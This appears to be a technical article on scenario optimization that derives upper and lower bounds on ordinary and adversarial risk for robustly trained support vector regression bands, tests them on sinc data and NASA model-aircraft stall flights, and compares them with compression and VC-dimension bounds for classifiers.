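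Lowering ρ to 0.05 makes the clean band 47% narrower and leaves 19 points outside, just under the maximum of 20, with another two on the edge. The narrow band is much more exposed to perturbations, because many more points lie close to its edges. Its adversarial complexity is 67, and the upper bound on its adversarial risk is 22%.

Training on five versions of each point brings the adversarial bound for ρ = 4 back down to 5.5% and widens the band by 13%, from 0.3765 to 0.4256. This robust band contains every training version, but seven disks still extend slightly outside it between the points that the program checked. The count includes those seven, so the certificate covers each whole disk even though training used only five points from it.

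With ρ = 0.05, robust training lowers the upper bound from 22% to 13% and widens the band by 24%. Compared with the robust band for ρ = 4, this band is 42% narrower, leaves 25 more disks partly outside and has an upper bound about 2.4 times as high. (Campi and colleagues put the reduction in width at about 58%, but 58% is the share of the width that remains.)

The robust band with ρ = 0.05 is 34% narrower than the clean band that contains every data point, and its upper bound on the adversarial risk is only slightly higher, at 13% instead of 11%. An engineer who expects perturbations of this size is therefore better off training on perturbed versions of all the points and letting the band miss some of them than enclosing all the clean data.

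The inflated band contains every disk. Four training versions lie on its edge, all outside the disks, so the count of four comes entirely from the second condition. The band is 8% wider than the robust band with ρ = 4, and its upper bound is a fifth lower, at 4.4%. Widening the band further could lower the bound only a little, because even a count of zero gives an upper bound of about 2.5% for N = 500 and β = 10⁻⁴. A much lower certificate would require more data.

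A smaller upper bound does not prove that the true risk is smaller. For ρ = 4, the adversarial risk lies between 1.6% and 11% for the clean band and between 0% and 5.5% for the robust one. These ranges overlap, so the certificates do not rule out a lower risk for the clean band. They do show that the clean band with ρ = 0.05 has a higher risk than the robust band with ρ = 4, because the clean band's risk is at least 7.2% and the robust band's is at most 5.5%. Only the two-sided theorem supports this conclusion, since it requires a lower bound as well as an upper one.

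Campi and colleagues cite critics who argue that training on perturbed data can increase overfitting and reduce accuracy on clean data. The bounds on the ordinary risk don't settle this question for the five bands. Robust training lowers the upper bound from 5.5% to 3.9% when ρ = 4, but raises it from 9.9% to 11% when ρ = 0.05. The rise may come from how complexity is counted. The robust band is wider, but its complexity includes all 19 points with a training version outside the band, even those whose clean version may be inside. Without a lower bound, the engineer cannot tell how close the actual risk is to 11%.

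This example shows how to use the bounds, and Campi and colleagues test them experimentally on flight data. An earlier simulation by Campi and Garatti compared the bounds with measured risks, but without perturbations. They drew 2,000 points around a sinc function and fitted a band with ρ ≈ 0.01. The complexity was 105, and with β = 10⁻⁴ the bounds were 3.2% and 8%. They repeated the training on 200 new data sets and measured the risk of each band on 10,000 fresh points. Each risk fell within the bounds for that band's complexity.

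This result is only weak evidence that the error probability is as low as 10⁻⁴, because 200 repetitions would still produce no errors 82% of the time if it were ten times higher. Confidence in that figure has to come from the proof. The simulation is more useful for checking whether the bounds are needlessly wide. The measured risks were spread over most of the range between the bounds, so much narrower ones would have failed in this example.

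### Risk against perturbation strength

Engineers rarely know exactly how strong the perturbations will be. Campi and colleagues therefore keep the trained band fixed and multiply how far every adversarial region extends by a factor λ, so that λ = 0 means no perturbation and λ = 1 gives the original regions. For each λ, the engineer repeats the count and plots the bound on the adversarial risk.

Only the first of the three conditions depends on λ, since the training versions have not changed. If each enlarged region contains the smaller ones, neither the count nor the bound can fall as λ increases. A training point safely inside the band is counted from the strength at which its region first crosses the edge. The engineer can compute the whole curve from these strengths without further training.

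Campi and colleagues plot the two bands with ρ = 0.05. For the clean band, the count rises from 21 at λ = 0 to 67 at λ = 1, and the upper bound rises from 9.9% to 22%. For the robust band, the count rises only from 25 to 32, and the upper bound from 11% to 13%. The clean band therefore has the better certificate without perturbations but the worse one at full strength. The lower bound for the robust band is available only from λ = 1 upwards. With a smaller disk, the four outer training versions lie outside the adversarial region, so Theorem 2 gives only an upper bound.

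An engineer can use such a plot to find the strongest perturbation that keeps the risk below a given limit. If the limit is 15%, then with 500 points and β = 10⁻⁴, the upper bound stays below it as long as the count is at most 39. The robust band stays within the limit even at full strength, but the clean band exceeds it at some strength between 0 and 1.

The plot can also show a critical strength at which the risk bound jumps. This happens if many training points reach the edge at almost the same λ, for instance because they are all at a similar distance from it. Someone who computes certificates at only two or three strengths could miss the jump.

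### Comparing several strengths or bands

Each bound on the curve is a separate certificate, so the error probabilities add up as they do for several candidate solutions. With h strengths, all the bounds hold simultaneously with confidence at least 1 − hβ. Campi and colleagues derive this correction for a user who picks the region with the best result from a set of adversarial regions with different radii.

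A continuous curve contains infinitely many strengths, so the engineer cannot sum β over all of them. But the adversarial risk of a fixed band never falls as the strength λ rises, so an upper bound for one strength also holds for every weaker one. The engineer can compute certificates for, say, 20 strengths and, for any value in between, use the certificate for the next higher strength. To keep an overall confidence of 99.99%, each certificate needs β = 5·10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁴. For 500 points and a count of 24, this raises the upper bound from 10.8% to 11.7%.

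Comparing bands works in the same way. The table of five bands contains ten certificates, one with and one without perturbations for each band. With β = 10⁻⁴, all ten hold simultaneously with confidence of at least 99.9%. Plotting two bands at 20 strengths each would require 40 certificates.

Engineers also need the correction when they use the certificates to choose ρ. In their simulation, Campi and Garatti trained bands for 15 values of ρ, starting at 1 and multiplying by 3/5 each time, and plotted each band's cost against the bounds on its risk. At first, lowering ρ reduced the cost sharply and raised the risk only moderately. Later reductions in cost came with a much higher risk. They chose the tenth value, about 0.01, which they also used for the 200 repetitions. With β = 10⁻⁴ for each band, all 15 certificates hold at once with confidence of at least 99.85%, so the chosen band's certificate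 holds with at least that confidence, however they chose the band.

The engineer has to fix the list of ρ values before looking at the data. If each new value depends on the results for earlier ones, setting h to the number of bands trained makes it too small, because other data would have led to other bands. A fine grid chosen in advance avoids this and has little downside.

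## Why counting training points bounds the risk

The certificates for the five bands come from counting training points, although the risk concerns new points. An argument with one extra point connects the two. Draw N + 1 points, train on the first N and test the solution on the last. Suppose that including the last point in training leaves the solution unchanged if the solution is safe on it, and changes the solution otherwise. The last point is then a support element of the full set exactly when the solution trained on the other N points fails on it. Since all the points are independent draws from P, each is equally likely to be a support element, and therefore

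average risk with N points = average number of support elements among N + 1 points, divided by N + 1.

Three points determine the band around one hundred patients, so this gives 3/101, or just under 3%, which is the average found in the simulation.

This equation describes an average over training sets, but a certificate has to hold for nearly every training set. The equation also assumes that adding a point on which the solution fails will change the solution, which is often not true when training uses relaxed constraints. The proof by Campi and colleagues deals with both problems.

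### A theorem about decision rules

In *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, Garatti and Campi consider any rule that turns a data set into a decision z, which could be a number, a set or a more complicated object. For each possible data point δ, some decisions are acceptable and the others are not. V(z) is the probability that z is unacceptable for a new point. A decision may be unacceptable for some of its own training points, so the theory can cover relaxed programs. The rule has to meet three consistency conditions for data sets of every size:

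- Permutation invariance: the order of the data points does not affect the decision.
- Stability under confirmation: adding points for which the decision is acceptable leaves it unchanged.
- Responsiveness to contradiction: adding points changes the decision if it is unacceptable for at least one of them.

The theorem also requires non-degeneracy, which means that with probability one the support elements alone reproduce the decision. If s is the number of support elements, then with probability at least 1 − β over training sets

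ε₋(s) ≤ V(z) ≤ ε₊(s),

where ε₋ and ε₊ are the risk-bounding functions from the regression example.

Campi and colleagues apply this theorem to the general relaxed program, in which a decision θ fails on δ′ when f(θ, δ′) is positive. They assume that, for any fixed θ, the probability that a new point has a training version δ′ with f(θ, δ′) = 0 is zero. Their Theorem 3 gives upper and lower bounds on the adversarial risk if each point's training versions lie inside its adversarial region. Theorem 4 drops this requirement and gives only the upper bound. Theorems 1 and 2, for regression, are special cases.

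The decision θ can be a production plan instead of a band. In an example from Garatti and Campi, without perturbations, a manufacturer plans production in 50 workplaces that share two limited resources. The amount of each resource needed per unit of output varies, and the manufacturer has 2,000 past records. A plan that respects both limits in every record depends on four of them, and with β = 10⁻⁶ the risk of running short is at most 1.4%. Relaxing the limits allows 50% more production, but the count rises to 46 and the risk lies between 0.9% and 4.7%.

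### Why the trained parameter is not enough

The five job times of 215, 220, 230, 240 and 290 seconds show what goes wrong if the decision is θ alone. This time the engineer trains on the clean times with ρ = 4, so the interval encloses all five. The engineer then judges the interval against errors of up to 10 seconds.

Suppose the 220-second job arrives last, and the other four jobs give an interval from 215 to 290 seconds. An error of −10 seconds would make the new job appear to take 210 seconds, so the interval fails on it. But adding the job to the training set doesn't change the interval, because the job's clean time is already inside it. The interval alone therefore violates responsiveness to contradiction.

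Ignoring this violation could produce a badly wrong certificate. Two jobs determine the interval, however large the errors are. With 500 measurements and β = 10⁻⁴, counting only those two jobs would give an upper bound below 3.9%, even if the errors were so large that every job could appear outside the interval, making the adversarial risk 100%.

Campi and colleagues therefore define the decision as θ paired with the list of training points that θ fails to protect. θ protects a point if f(θ, δ′) ≤ 0 for every version δ′ in the point's adversarial region and in its training set of versions. For the first four jobs, the pair is the interval from 215 to 290 and the list {215, 290}, because errors can push both extreme jobs outside the interval. Adding the 220-second job leaves the interval unchanged but extends the list to {215, 220, 290}, so the pair changes, as responsiveness requires.

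The list has to record repeated values. If another job also took 220 seconds, the interval would fail on it too, and the pair would change only if the list contained 220 twice. Garatti and Campi had already used such a list for relaxed programs without perturbations. In their later work on non-convex programs, they replaced the list with the number of violated points, which also changes whenever the solution stays the same and fails on a new point.

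We need the list only for the proof. Only θ determines whether a pair is acceptable for a new point, so V(z) is the probability that θ fails to protect a new point.

### Checking the consistency conditions

The order of the points affects neither the optimisation program nor the list, so the pair satisfies permutation invariance.

To show stability, suppose θ protects every new point. Giving each of these points a slack of zero makes the old solution feasible for the larger program at the same cost. If the larger program had a lower-cost solution, dropping its new slack variables would give a solution to the original program that costs less than the optimum, which is impossible. Several solutions may share the lowest cost, so the program needs a fixed tie-break rule. For regression, Campi and colleagues choose the smallest γ and then the centre line with the smallest absolute value of b.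 The same argument shows that the rule selects θ again. None of the new points joins the list, so the whole pair stays the same.

Responsiveness follows from how the list is built. If θ fails to protect a new point and retraining leaves θ the same, the new point has to go on the list. The pair therefore changes whether or not θ does.

### The support elements are the points counted

To apply the general theorem, Campi and colleagues show that the adversarial complexity counts the support elements of the pair. These are the points with a failing version or a training version exactly on the boundary.

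A point with a failing version is always a support element, because removing it either changes θ or shortens the list.

A protected point whose training versions all lie strictly inside the boundary is never a support element. Suppose removing the point allowed a solution θ′ with lower cost than θ. Because the program is convex, a small step from θ towards θ′ would lower the cost and still satisfy the remaining constraints. The removed point's constraints hold strictly at θ, so a small enough step would satisfy them too, which contradicts the optimality of θ.

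The remaining case is a protected point with a training version exactly on the boundary. If removing the point leaves θ unchanged, the other N − 1 points determine θ. The removed point is independent of them, so by assumption the probability that one of its training versions lies on the boundary of this solution is zero. A protected point with a training version on the boundary is therefore a support element with probability one.

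In the example with five jobs, removing the 215-second or the 290-second job changes the interval, and removing the 220-second job shortens the list. Removing either of the other two has no effect. The pair of interval and list therefore has three support elements, and the adversarial complexity is also three.

The pair is also non-degenerate. The uncounted points impose only constraints that hold with strict inequality, so removing all of them together leaves θ unchanged. The list stays the same too, because it contains only counted points.

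### From support elements to the two bounds

The general theorem uses the weights from the wait-and-judge proof, which still apply under the conditions on the decision rule. Suppose a decision is trained on k points alone, all k points support it, and it is acceptable for the other m − k points. Stability then ensures that training on all m points gives the same decision. Conversely, if the k points are the support elements of the full set, non-degeneracy implies that training on them alone gives the same decision as the full set, and responsiveness implies that this decision is acceptable for the other points.

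So, as before, decisions with k support elements and V = v have weight C(m, k)(1 − v)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, and the weighted probabilities add up to one for every m.

Garatti and Campi combine these totals for different values of m. They start with the total for N, subtract β/(2N) times each of the N totals for smaller training sets, and subtract β/(6N) times each of the 3N totals for sizes from N + 1 to 4N. Each total is one, so the result is

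1 − N · β/(2N) − 3N · β/(6N) = 1 − β.

With t = 1 − v, the combined weight of decisions with k support elements is the left side of the equation that defines the risk-bounding functions, minus its right side. This weight is zero at the equation's two solutions and positive only between them, when v lies between ε₋(k) and ε₊(k). Decisions outside these bounds therefore have zero or negative weight, so discarding them leaves a total of at least 1 − β. Adding back the subtracted terms for the decisions within the bounds can only increase this total. The result is the probability that V lies within the bounds, which is therefore at least 1 − β.

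The choice of 3N larger sizes is for convenience. Garatti and Campi prove the theorem for any number of larger sizes, and note that a different number can sometimes give tighter bounds when N is fairly small.

A numerical test of how precisely the risk can be estimated from the count used 1,000 random training points with 400 coordinates each. The solution consisted of the largest value of each coordinate, so it failed on any new point that exceeded at least one of these 400 maxima. The count was the number of training points that supplied at least one maximum. The calculation was repeated 100,000 times for each of two distributions. The spread of the risk differed greatly between the distributions, but in both cases the pairs of count and risk were concentrated within the bounds. An engineer who knew the distribution could estimate the risk more precisely, but only within the narrow range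 already set by the count.

### Training versions outside the adversarial region

If Â extends beyond A, the lower bound still holds for V, the probability that θ fails on at least one version in A or Â. It may not hold for the adversarial risk, which may be smaller than V.

The lower bound can be far above the ordinary risk. Suppose job times are spread evenly between 200 and 300 seconds, and the engineer trains on 500 jobs with errors of −50, 0 and +50 seconds and ρ = 0.012. At each edge of the interval, 41 jobs then have a training version outside and one has a version exactly on the edge, so the count is 84. The interval typically runs from about 158 to 342 seconds, which covers every possible clean job time, so its ordinary risk is zero. With β = 10⁻⁴, however, the lower bound is 7.2% for a count of 67 and higher for 84. This bound is correct for the probability of failing under one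 of the training errors, but false for the ordinary risk.

Leaving Â out of the definition of an acceptable decision does not avoid the problem, because a new point could then have its whole adversarial region inside the band but a training version outside it. The band would be acceptable for this point, yet adding the point to the training set could move the band, violating stability under confirmation.

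### How much the assumptions matter

The proof uses the independence of the training points both for the weights (1 − v)ᵐ⁻ᵏ and for points on the boundary. Suppose a file of 500 job times contains only 100 independent measurements, each entered five times. Five copies lie on each edge of the clean interval, so an engineer who treats all 500 entries as independent counts ten points. The wait-and-judge bound for N = 500 and β = 10⁻⁴ is 6.3%. With the 100 independent measurements and a count of two, the bound is about 16%.

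In regression, the assumption about the boundary holds when y has a density. For a fixed band and a given input u, each of the M training versions lies exactly on an edge for at most two values of y, and these values, at most 2M in total, have probability zero. The discrete labels in classification can violate the assumption. Garatti and Campi relax it slightly for a manufacturer whose penalty is the square of the larger shortage, which makes f zero for every plan within the limits. They show that it is enough for plans to have probability zero of lying on the boundary of a new record's constraint.

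Convexity ensures that a point away from the boundary cannot be a support element. Without convexity, the count can miss support elements. Suppose a planner must choose between two plans. The cheap plan fails on one training scenario and incurs a large penalty, while the expensive plan satisfies every scenario with a margin. Training selects the expensive plan, and the count is zero because no scenario touches or violates that plan's constraints. But removing the scenario on which the cheap plan fails would make the cheap plan optimal, so there is one support element. Garatti and Campi's later theory doesn't require convexity, because its count includes enough points to reproduce the solution.

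The proof also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. A numerical solver stops slightly short, so a point that should lie on the edge may appear just inside. The engineer can allow for this by also counting every point within the solver's tolerance of the edge. Stopping training long before the optimum is a more serious problem, because every training point may then have influenced the result, even those far inside the band. Counting only points near the edge could then miss most of the support elements.

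Finally, before seeing the training set, the engineer has to fix the rule that assigns an adversarial region to each point. A point's region may depend on that point, for instance by being larger where measurements are less reliable. But if the engineer looks at the trained band and then picks the radius with the most attractive certificate, the region depends on the whole training set. As with the choice of ρ, the correction for several certificates repairs this only if the engineer listed the candidate radii in advance.

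### Checking whether a region lies inside the band

To count the training points correctly, the engineer has to determine whether each adversarial region lies entirely inside the band, even though it usually contains infinitely many points. If the region is a ball, Campi and colleagues check that the data point itself is inside the band and then find the distance r* from it to the nearest point on the upper or lower edge. A ball of radius r lies inside the band exactly when r ≤ r*, so the engineer needs to find r* only once for each training point to know the count for every radius.

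For a straight band and ordinary Euclidean distance, there is an explicit formula:

r* = (γ − |y − w·u − b|)/√(1 + ‖w‖²).

Other norms require solving two convex programs, one for each edge. Efficient methods also exist for boxes and ellipsoids.

Consider a band with centre line y = 2u and width γ = 10, and a data point 4 units above the centre line. The upper edge is 6 units directly above the point, but the shortest distance to it is 6/√5 ≈ 2.68 units, up and to the left. A disk of radius 2.8 around the point therefore extends outside the band. Its centre and its top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points all lie inside, so an engineer who checked only those five points would miss the failure.

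For a curved band, finding the nearest edge point may be a non-convex problem. A solver that returns only a local minimum can overestimate the distance and classify an unsafe region as safe. Some families of curves, such as Bernstein polynomials, avoid this difficulty because the engineer can use sum-of-squares optimisation, which finds guaranteed bounds for polynomial problems. If such methods fail, Campi and colleagues suggest checking a fine grid of points in each region, an approximation they describe as often effective.

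### What happens after a miscount

The upper bound ε₊ increases with the count, so overcounting is safe. Checking for failures only at grid points can make the count too low but never too high, because every failure it finds is real but it can miss failures between grid points. The stated upper bound may then be false far more often than β allows.

For the robust band with ρ = 4 from the sinc example, checking each disk only at its five training versions would lower the count from seven to three and the upper bound from 5.5% to 3.9%. The 3.9% certificate is valid for an adversarial region containing only those five versions, but not for the whole disk.

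A grid can give a safe count if the engineer adds a margin. Suppose f changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every point in the region lies within h of a grid point. If f ≤ −Lh at every grid point, then f ≤ 0 throughout the region. Counting every training point that fails this stricter test can overstate the complexity but not understate it. In the example with slope 2, L is √5. With h = 0.1, the engineer would count a training point if any of its grid points lies outside the band, or inside it but less than about 0.22 units vertically from the edge.

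Unlike the upper bound, the lower bound ε₋ remains valid with an undercount, but an overcount can push it above the true risk. An engineer with a plain grid count s₁ and a safe overcount s₂ can therefore use ε₋(s₁) as the lower bound and ε₊(s₂) as the upper bound. Both bounds hold simultaneously with confidence at least 1 − β if Â lies inside A.

An attack search, which looks for a perturbation that makes the solution fail, has the same weakness as a grid. Any failure it finds proves that the point belongs in the count, but it can miss failures, so an unsuccessful search does not prove that the region is safe. For the clean band with ρ = 0.05, a search that found only 39 of the 67 vulnerable points would put the upper bound at about 15% instead of 22%. If the search is a fixed procedure that depends only on the data point and the trained solution, the general theorem still gives a valid bound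 on the probability that the search succeeds on a new point. The count must then include the points where the search succeeds and those that have a training version on or outside the edge. This bound does not cover a stronger attacker, which may succeed more often.

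## Aircraft stall data tested on new flights

After testing the bounds on synthetic sinc data, Campi and colleagues tested them on measurements from a model aircraft that NASA flew into stall. They withheld four entire flights from training and used them for part of the test.

### A model aircraft at 5.5% of full size

Loss of control in flight is the largest category of fatal accidents for commercial jets. In these accidents, the aircraft leaves its normal operating range and no longer responds predictably to the pilot. Testing this on an airliner would be too dangerous, so NASA's Langley Research Center uses the Generic Transport Model, a remotely piloted aircraft with two turbine engines and a wingspan of about two metres. Jordan, Foster and colleagues explain in *AirSTAR* that the model's designers scaled its weight, inertia and controls as well as its dimensions. It therefore moves as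 a full-size aircraft would, but about four times faster.

The data come from 16 flights. In each one, the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) rose until the aircraft stalled, and the pilot then recovered. The output y is the lift coefficient, a dimensionless measure of lift. The inputs are the angle of attack and the sideslip angle, which measures how far to one side of the nose the air comes from. All the flights followed the same plan, but the aircraft's responses differed considerably. *Quantification and Decomposition of Uncertainty Using Sliced-Normal Distribution* (RoyChowdhury, Crespo and Lam, 2026) reports the same variability in upset flights of this aircraft. NASA wants a prediction band with a known error rate to assess autopilots during upsets and to make flight simulators more realistic.

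The first 12 flights produced 36,006 data points, from which Campi and colleagues drew 1,350 at random for training. They also drew two test sets of 5,000 points each, one from the remaining points of the same 12 flights and one from the 12,002 points of the other four flights.

The perturbations represent differences between flights, not attacks. Campi and colleagues found that an ellipsoid around each data point typically contains these differences. Its semi-axes are 0.2 for the angle of attack, 0.02 for the lift coefficient and 0.5 + 0.5|ψ| for the sideslip angle ψ, so the ellipsoid is longer at larger sideslip angles.

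### Two bands for the lift coefficient

Both bands use fourth-order polynomials in the two inputs and a penalty weight ρ large enough to leave no training version outside. The non-robust band comes from the 1,350 data points alone. For the robust band, Campi and colleagues replaced each data point with 15 points on the surface of its ellipsoid. Because both bands have polynomial edges, the researchers could find the nearest edge points exactly and avoid the miscounts a grid can cause. They set β = 10⁻⁴.

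| | Non-robust band | Robust band |
|---|---|---|
| Width γ | 0.127 | 0.150 |
| Complexity without perturbation | 16 | 14 |
| Bounds on the ordinary risk | 0.27–3.17% | at most 2.93% |
| Error rate on new points from the 12 design flights | 1.36% | 0.20% |
| Adversarial complexity | 108 | 14 |
| Bounds on the adversarial risk | 4.8–12.0% | 0.20–2.93% |
| Error rate on the four other flights | 1.92% | 0.34% |
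| Four times that error rate | 7.6% | 1.36% |

The non-robust band has 16 data points on its edge, and the ellipsoids of another 92 cross that edge. The robust band has the same count with and without perturbation, so the ellipsoids of the other 1,336 training points lie entirely inside it. Fifteen surface points per ellipsoid were enough here, but five per disk were too few in the sinc example.

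Robust training cuts the upper bound on the adversarial risk by a factor of four and widens the band by 0.023, or 18%. The lower bound on the risk is 4.8% for the non-robust band, which is above the upper bound for the robust one, so the certificates establish that the robust band has the lower adversarial risk. Most of the extra width seems to be needed for errors in the lift coefficient, because tolerating an error of 0.02 in lift alone would require 0.02 of extra width. That leaves about 0.003 for errors in the two angles.

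Part of this problem also has an a priori bound. If the polynomials include every term up to degree four, each band has 16 adjustable numbers: 14 coefficients, the constant b and the width γ. The binomial formula then bounds the ordinary risk of the non-robust band at 2.6%, which is tighter than the 3.17% computed after training. The same was true of the smallest interval, because it also has as many support elements as variables. But the binomial formula doesn't bound this band's adversarial risk, because its training did not use the ellipsoids, so the 12.0% figure requires the count.

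### New points from the same flights

On the first test set, the non-robust band fails on 68 of the 5,000 points, or 1.36%, which is well within its bounds of 0.27% and 3.17%. The robust band fails on only 10 points, or 0.2%, about a fifteenth of its upper bound. The certified upper bounds on the ordinary risk are nearly the same for the two bands, at 3.17% and 2.93%, but the robust band fails about a seventh as often in the test. The robust band's count of 14 comes from perturbed versions of points that touch its edge, though the clean points are usually some way inside.

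Successive measurements within a flight are far from independent. Each flight supplied about 3,000 points. *Subscale Flight Testing for Aircraft Loss of Control* (Cox, Cunningham and Jordan) reports that the aircraft sends 200 telemetry messages a second and that each straight leg of a flight allows only 10 to 20 seconds under test conditions. If the stall data were recorded at this rate, 3,000 points span 15 seconds and the training points from one flight are on average 0.13 seconds apart, so neighbouring points must have almost the same angles and lift.

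Campi and colleagues describe their random sample as approximately independent. This is accurate if P gives each of the 36,006 points the same probability. Drawing 1,350 points at random from this fixed pool is practically the same as drawing them independently from P, however closely the points in the pool depend on one another. The first test set comes from the same pool, so it tests the theorem when its assumptions nearly hold. With this P, however, the certificate applies only to the 12 flights that NASA has already flown, and most test points are within a fraction of a second of a training point from the same flight.

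As evidence about the error probability β, a single training set is even weaker than the 200 repetitions of the sinc simulation.

### Why multiply by four?

The adversarial risk is harder to check on the new flights, because it depends on every version in a point's ellipsoid and a flight supplies only one. Campi and colleagues considered treating four points from the four new flights as four draws from the same ellipsoid. A group would count as a failure if any of its four points lay outside the band. They found it unworkable to sort the points into such groups, so they multiplied the error rate by four instead. This gives 7.6% for the non-robust band and 1.36% for the robust one, both within the bounds. (Four times 1.92% is 7.68%, which they give as 7.6%.)

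Multiplying by four overstates the risk when several points in a group fail together. The 5,000 test points would form 1,250 groups of four, and the non-robust band fails on 96 of the points. If every failure were in a different group, 96 groups would fail, or 7.7%. If there were four failures in each affected group, only 24 groups would fail, or 1.9%. The estimate would drop below the lower bound of 4.8% if the failures fell in fewer than 60 groups. Some clustering is likely because the points in a group would have similar angles and lift, so when one lies outside the band, the others are probably near the edge.

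The proxy also understates the risk, because four points cannot represent all the versions in an ellipsoid. The training data give an idea of how large this effect can be, since none of the 1,350 points lies outside the non-robust band but 108 of their ellipsoids extend beyond it.

Campi and colleagues acknowledge both errors, call the proxy the best they could manage and say they hoped the errors would roughly cancel. The data do not show whether they do. The agreement with the bounds also depends on the multiplier of four, which comes from how many flights happened to be left over. Multiplying by three, five or six would also have put both bands within their bounds, but the non-robust band would have been too low at 3.8% with a multiplier of two and too high at 13.4% with a multiplier of seven.

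A simpler comparison needs no multiplier. If each point of a new flight is a perturbed version, within the ellipsoid, of a point drawn from the pool, the error rate on new flights cannot exceed the adversarial risk. It should therefore be below the upper bounds of 12.0% and 2.93%, and the observed rates of 1.92% and 0.34% are. But this is a lenient test, because the new flights were similar enough to the old ones that 1.92% is also below 3.17%, the non-robust band's bound without any perturbation. An engineer who had ignored the differences between flights would also have stated a bound that held on these four flights.

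### Four new flights are a small sample

The second test set has 5,000 points from only four flights, and the error rates do not show how the 96 failures were distributed among them. All 96 could have come from one flight. If one flight in ten behaved very differently from the rest, there would be a 66% chance that a test set of four flights included no such flights.

A certificate for the next flight would have to treat each flight as one scenario, with a constraint for every point in it. The risk would then be the probability that a new flight leaves the band at any moment. This is stricter than measuring the share of points outside the band, since one stray point makes the whole flight a failure. Using flights as scenarios also reduces N from 1,350 to 12. The a priori bound on the risk, with β = 10⁻⁴, is then 54% even for a program with one variable, and with 16 variables there is no guarantee.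 Lowering the bound for 16 variables to 5% would take about 700 flights. Cox and his co-authors count 58 research flights with this aircraft from 2009 to 2011, across all experiments.

Simulation can supply that many flights. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) aims to warn a pilot a quarter of a second before a manoeuvre becomes unsafe, and each of its draws is a simulated aircraft and its entire trajectory. The guarantee depends on the assumption that the real aircraft is one more draw from the same distribution of aircraft parameters. Fitting a probability model to the recorded points would not remove the dependence between them either. RoyChowdhury and colleagues fit theirs by maximising the product of the densities at the individual points, which treats the points as independent.

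Campi and colleagues also do not say whether they studied all 16 flights or only the 12 design flights to find the ellipsoid's shape. If the four test flights contributed, they had already influenced the region they were supposed to test. This would not affect the certificate for the pool of 12 flights, provided the shape did not depend on which 1,350 points were drawn for training.

### How to test the bounds more strictly

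The theorem and the ellipsoid need separate tests. The theorem concerns fresh points from the pool, each surrounded by a known ellipsoid, and the first test set already contains 5,000 such points. Campi and colleagues could count how many of these ellipsoids cross the edge of each band, using the same calculation as for the training points. They describe this as the natural check for synthetic data, but it does not require synthetic data. The bounds predict that between 240 and 600 of the 5,000 ellipsoids cross the edge of the non-robust band, and between 10 and 146 cross the edge of the robust band. Repeating the procedure with several hundred random training sets from the pool would show how often the bounds fail and whether they are needlessly wide.

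Testing the ellipsoid requires new flights. An engineer would fix its shape using only the design flights, then report the error rate for each new flight separately. The engineer could also vary which four of the 16 existing flights to hold out. The 1,820 possible choices overlap, so they would not be independent tests, but they would show whether the result depends on which four flights Campi and colleagues held out.

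The robust band fails less often on the new flights than the non-robust band, but it is also 18% wider, and any band fails less often when it is widened around the same centre. Widening the non-robust band to 0.150 and testing it on the same four flights would separate the effect of the extra width from the effect of training on the ellipsoids.

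## Support vector classifiers and the bounds of statistical learning theory

The prediction bands for the sinc curve and the aircraft came from support vector regression. Its counterpart for classification is the support vector machine, which separates two classes of labelled points, such as genuine and forged banknotes. Many of the bounds that statistical learning theory gives for these classifiers depend on the richness of the model class instead of a count of training points. *A Survey on Scenario Theory, Complexity, and Compression-Based Learning and Generalization* (Rocchetta, Mey and Oliehoek, 2023) compares these bounds with scenario bounds on 13 real problems without perturbations.

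### A margin around the boundary

Each scenario consists of a vector of features x and a label y, which is +1 or −1. A linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x − b, so it is correct when y(w·x − b) is positive. Training minimises

‖w‖ + ρ(ξ₁ + ... + ξ_N)

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ − b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every point i.

A point with zero slack must lie on the correct side of the boundary, at least the margin 1/‖w‖ away from it. The support vectors are the training points that lie exactly at the margin, closer to the boundary than the margin, or on the wrong side. The number of support vectors is the complexity, which the engineer uses to compute ε₊. As in regression, a kernel can replace the flat boundary with a curved one.

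Scenario theory bounds the probability V that a new point violates the margin, that is, y(w·x − b) < 1. Every misclassified point violates the margin, so an upper bound on V is also an upper bound on the misclassification rate. Points that violate the margin can still be classified correctly, so a lower bound on V may exceed the misclassification rate.

This stricter criterion also protects against perturbations. If a point is on the correct side of the margin, moving it by less than 1/‖w‖ cannot take it across the boundary, so the share of new points that such a move could cause to be misclassified is at most V. With ‖w‖ = 5, the bound on V covers every perturbation of x shorter than 0.2. ‖w‖ is known only after training, but β needs no correction because the argument holds for every w. With a kernel, the margin is a distance in feature space, so the engineer has to work out how far a perturbation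 of x moves the point in that space.

### Bounds from the model class and from compression

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with n features, it is n + 1. In the plane, for example, straight lines can split three points in all eight ways, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen. If the VC dimension is d, a standard bound states that with probability at least 1 − β, every classifier in the class satisfies

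misclassification rate ≤ training error + √(2d ln(eN/d)/N) + √(ln(1/β)/(2N)),

where e ≈ 2.718. Learning theorists call a guarantee for all classifiers in a class at once uniform convergence.

A tighter bound is available when the data are separable, meaning that some classifier in the class fits them without error. For a support vector machine trained on such data, Rocchetta and colleagues use 2(d ln 4 + ln(1/β))/(N − 2d). This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the general bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

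Compression bounds use the fact that the support vectors alone reproduce the classifier. Suppose an engineer chooses k positions in the training set in advance and trains only on the points there. The other N − k points are independent of the resulting classifier. If its error rate exceeds ε, it classifies all of them correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. Adding this up over all C(N, k) choices of positions, and dividing β among the possible values of k, gives the bound for separable data:

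misclassification rate ≤ (ln C(N, k) + ln N + ln(1/β))/(N − k).

Adding a term for every subset makes the bound looser than necessary, because only one subset supports the solution. The scenario proof avoids much of this looseness because its weights for the different counts and risks sum to one.

The table gives these bounds for 500 training points with nine features and β = 10⁻⁴. In the third case, 25 training points are misclassified, so we use the compression bound for non-separable data, which contains a square root, as the VC bound does.

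| Bound | Separable, 3 support vectors | Separable, 10 support vectors | Not separable, 67 support vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 3.8% | 6.3% | 22% |
| Compression | 6.5% | 12.7% | 55% |
| VC dimension | 9.6% | 9.6% | 59% |

The scenario bound is the lowest in all three cases, even though it covers margin violations as well as errors. With ten support vectors, however, the binomial a priori bound is even lower, at 5.1%.

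### Thirteen data sets

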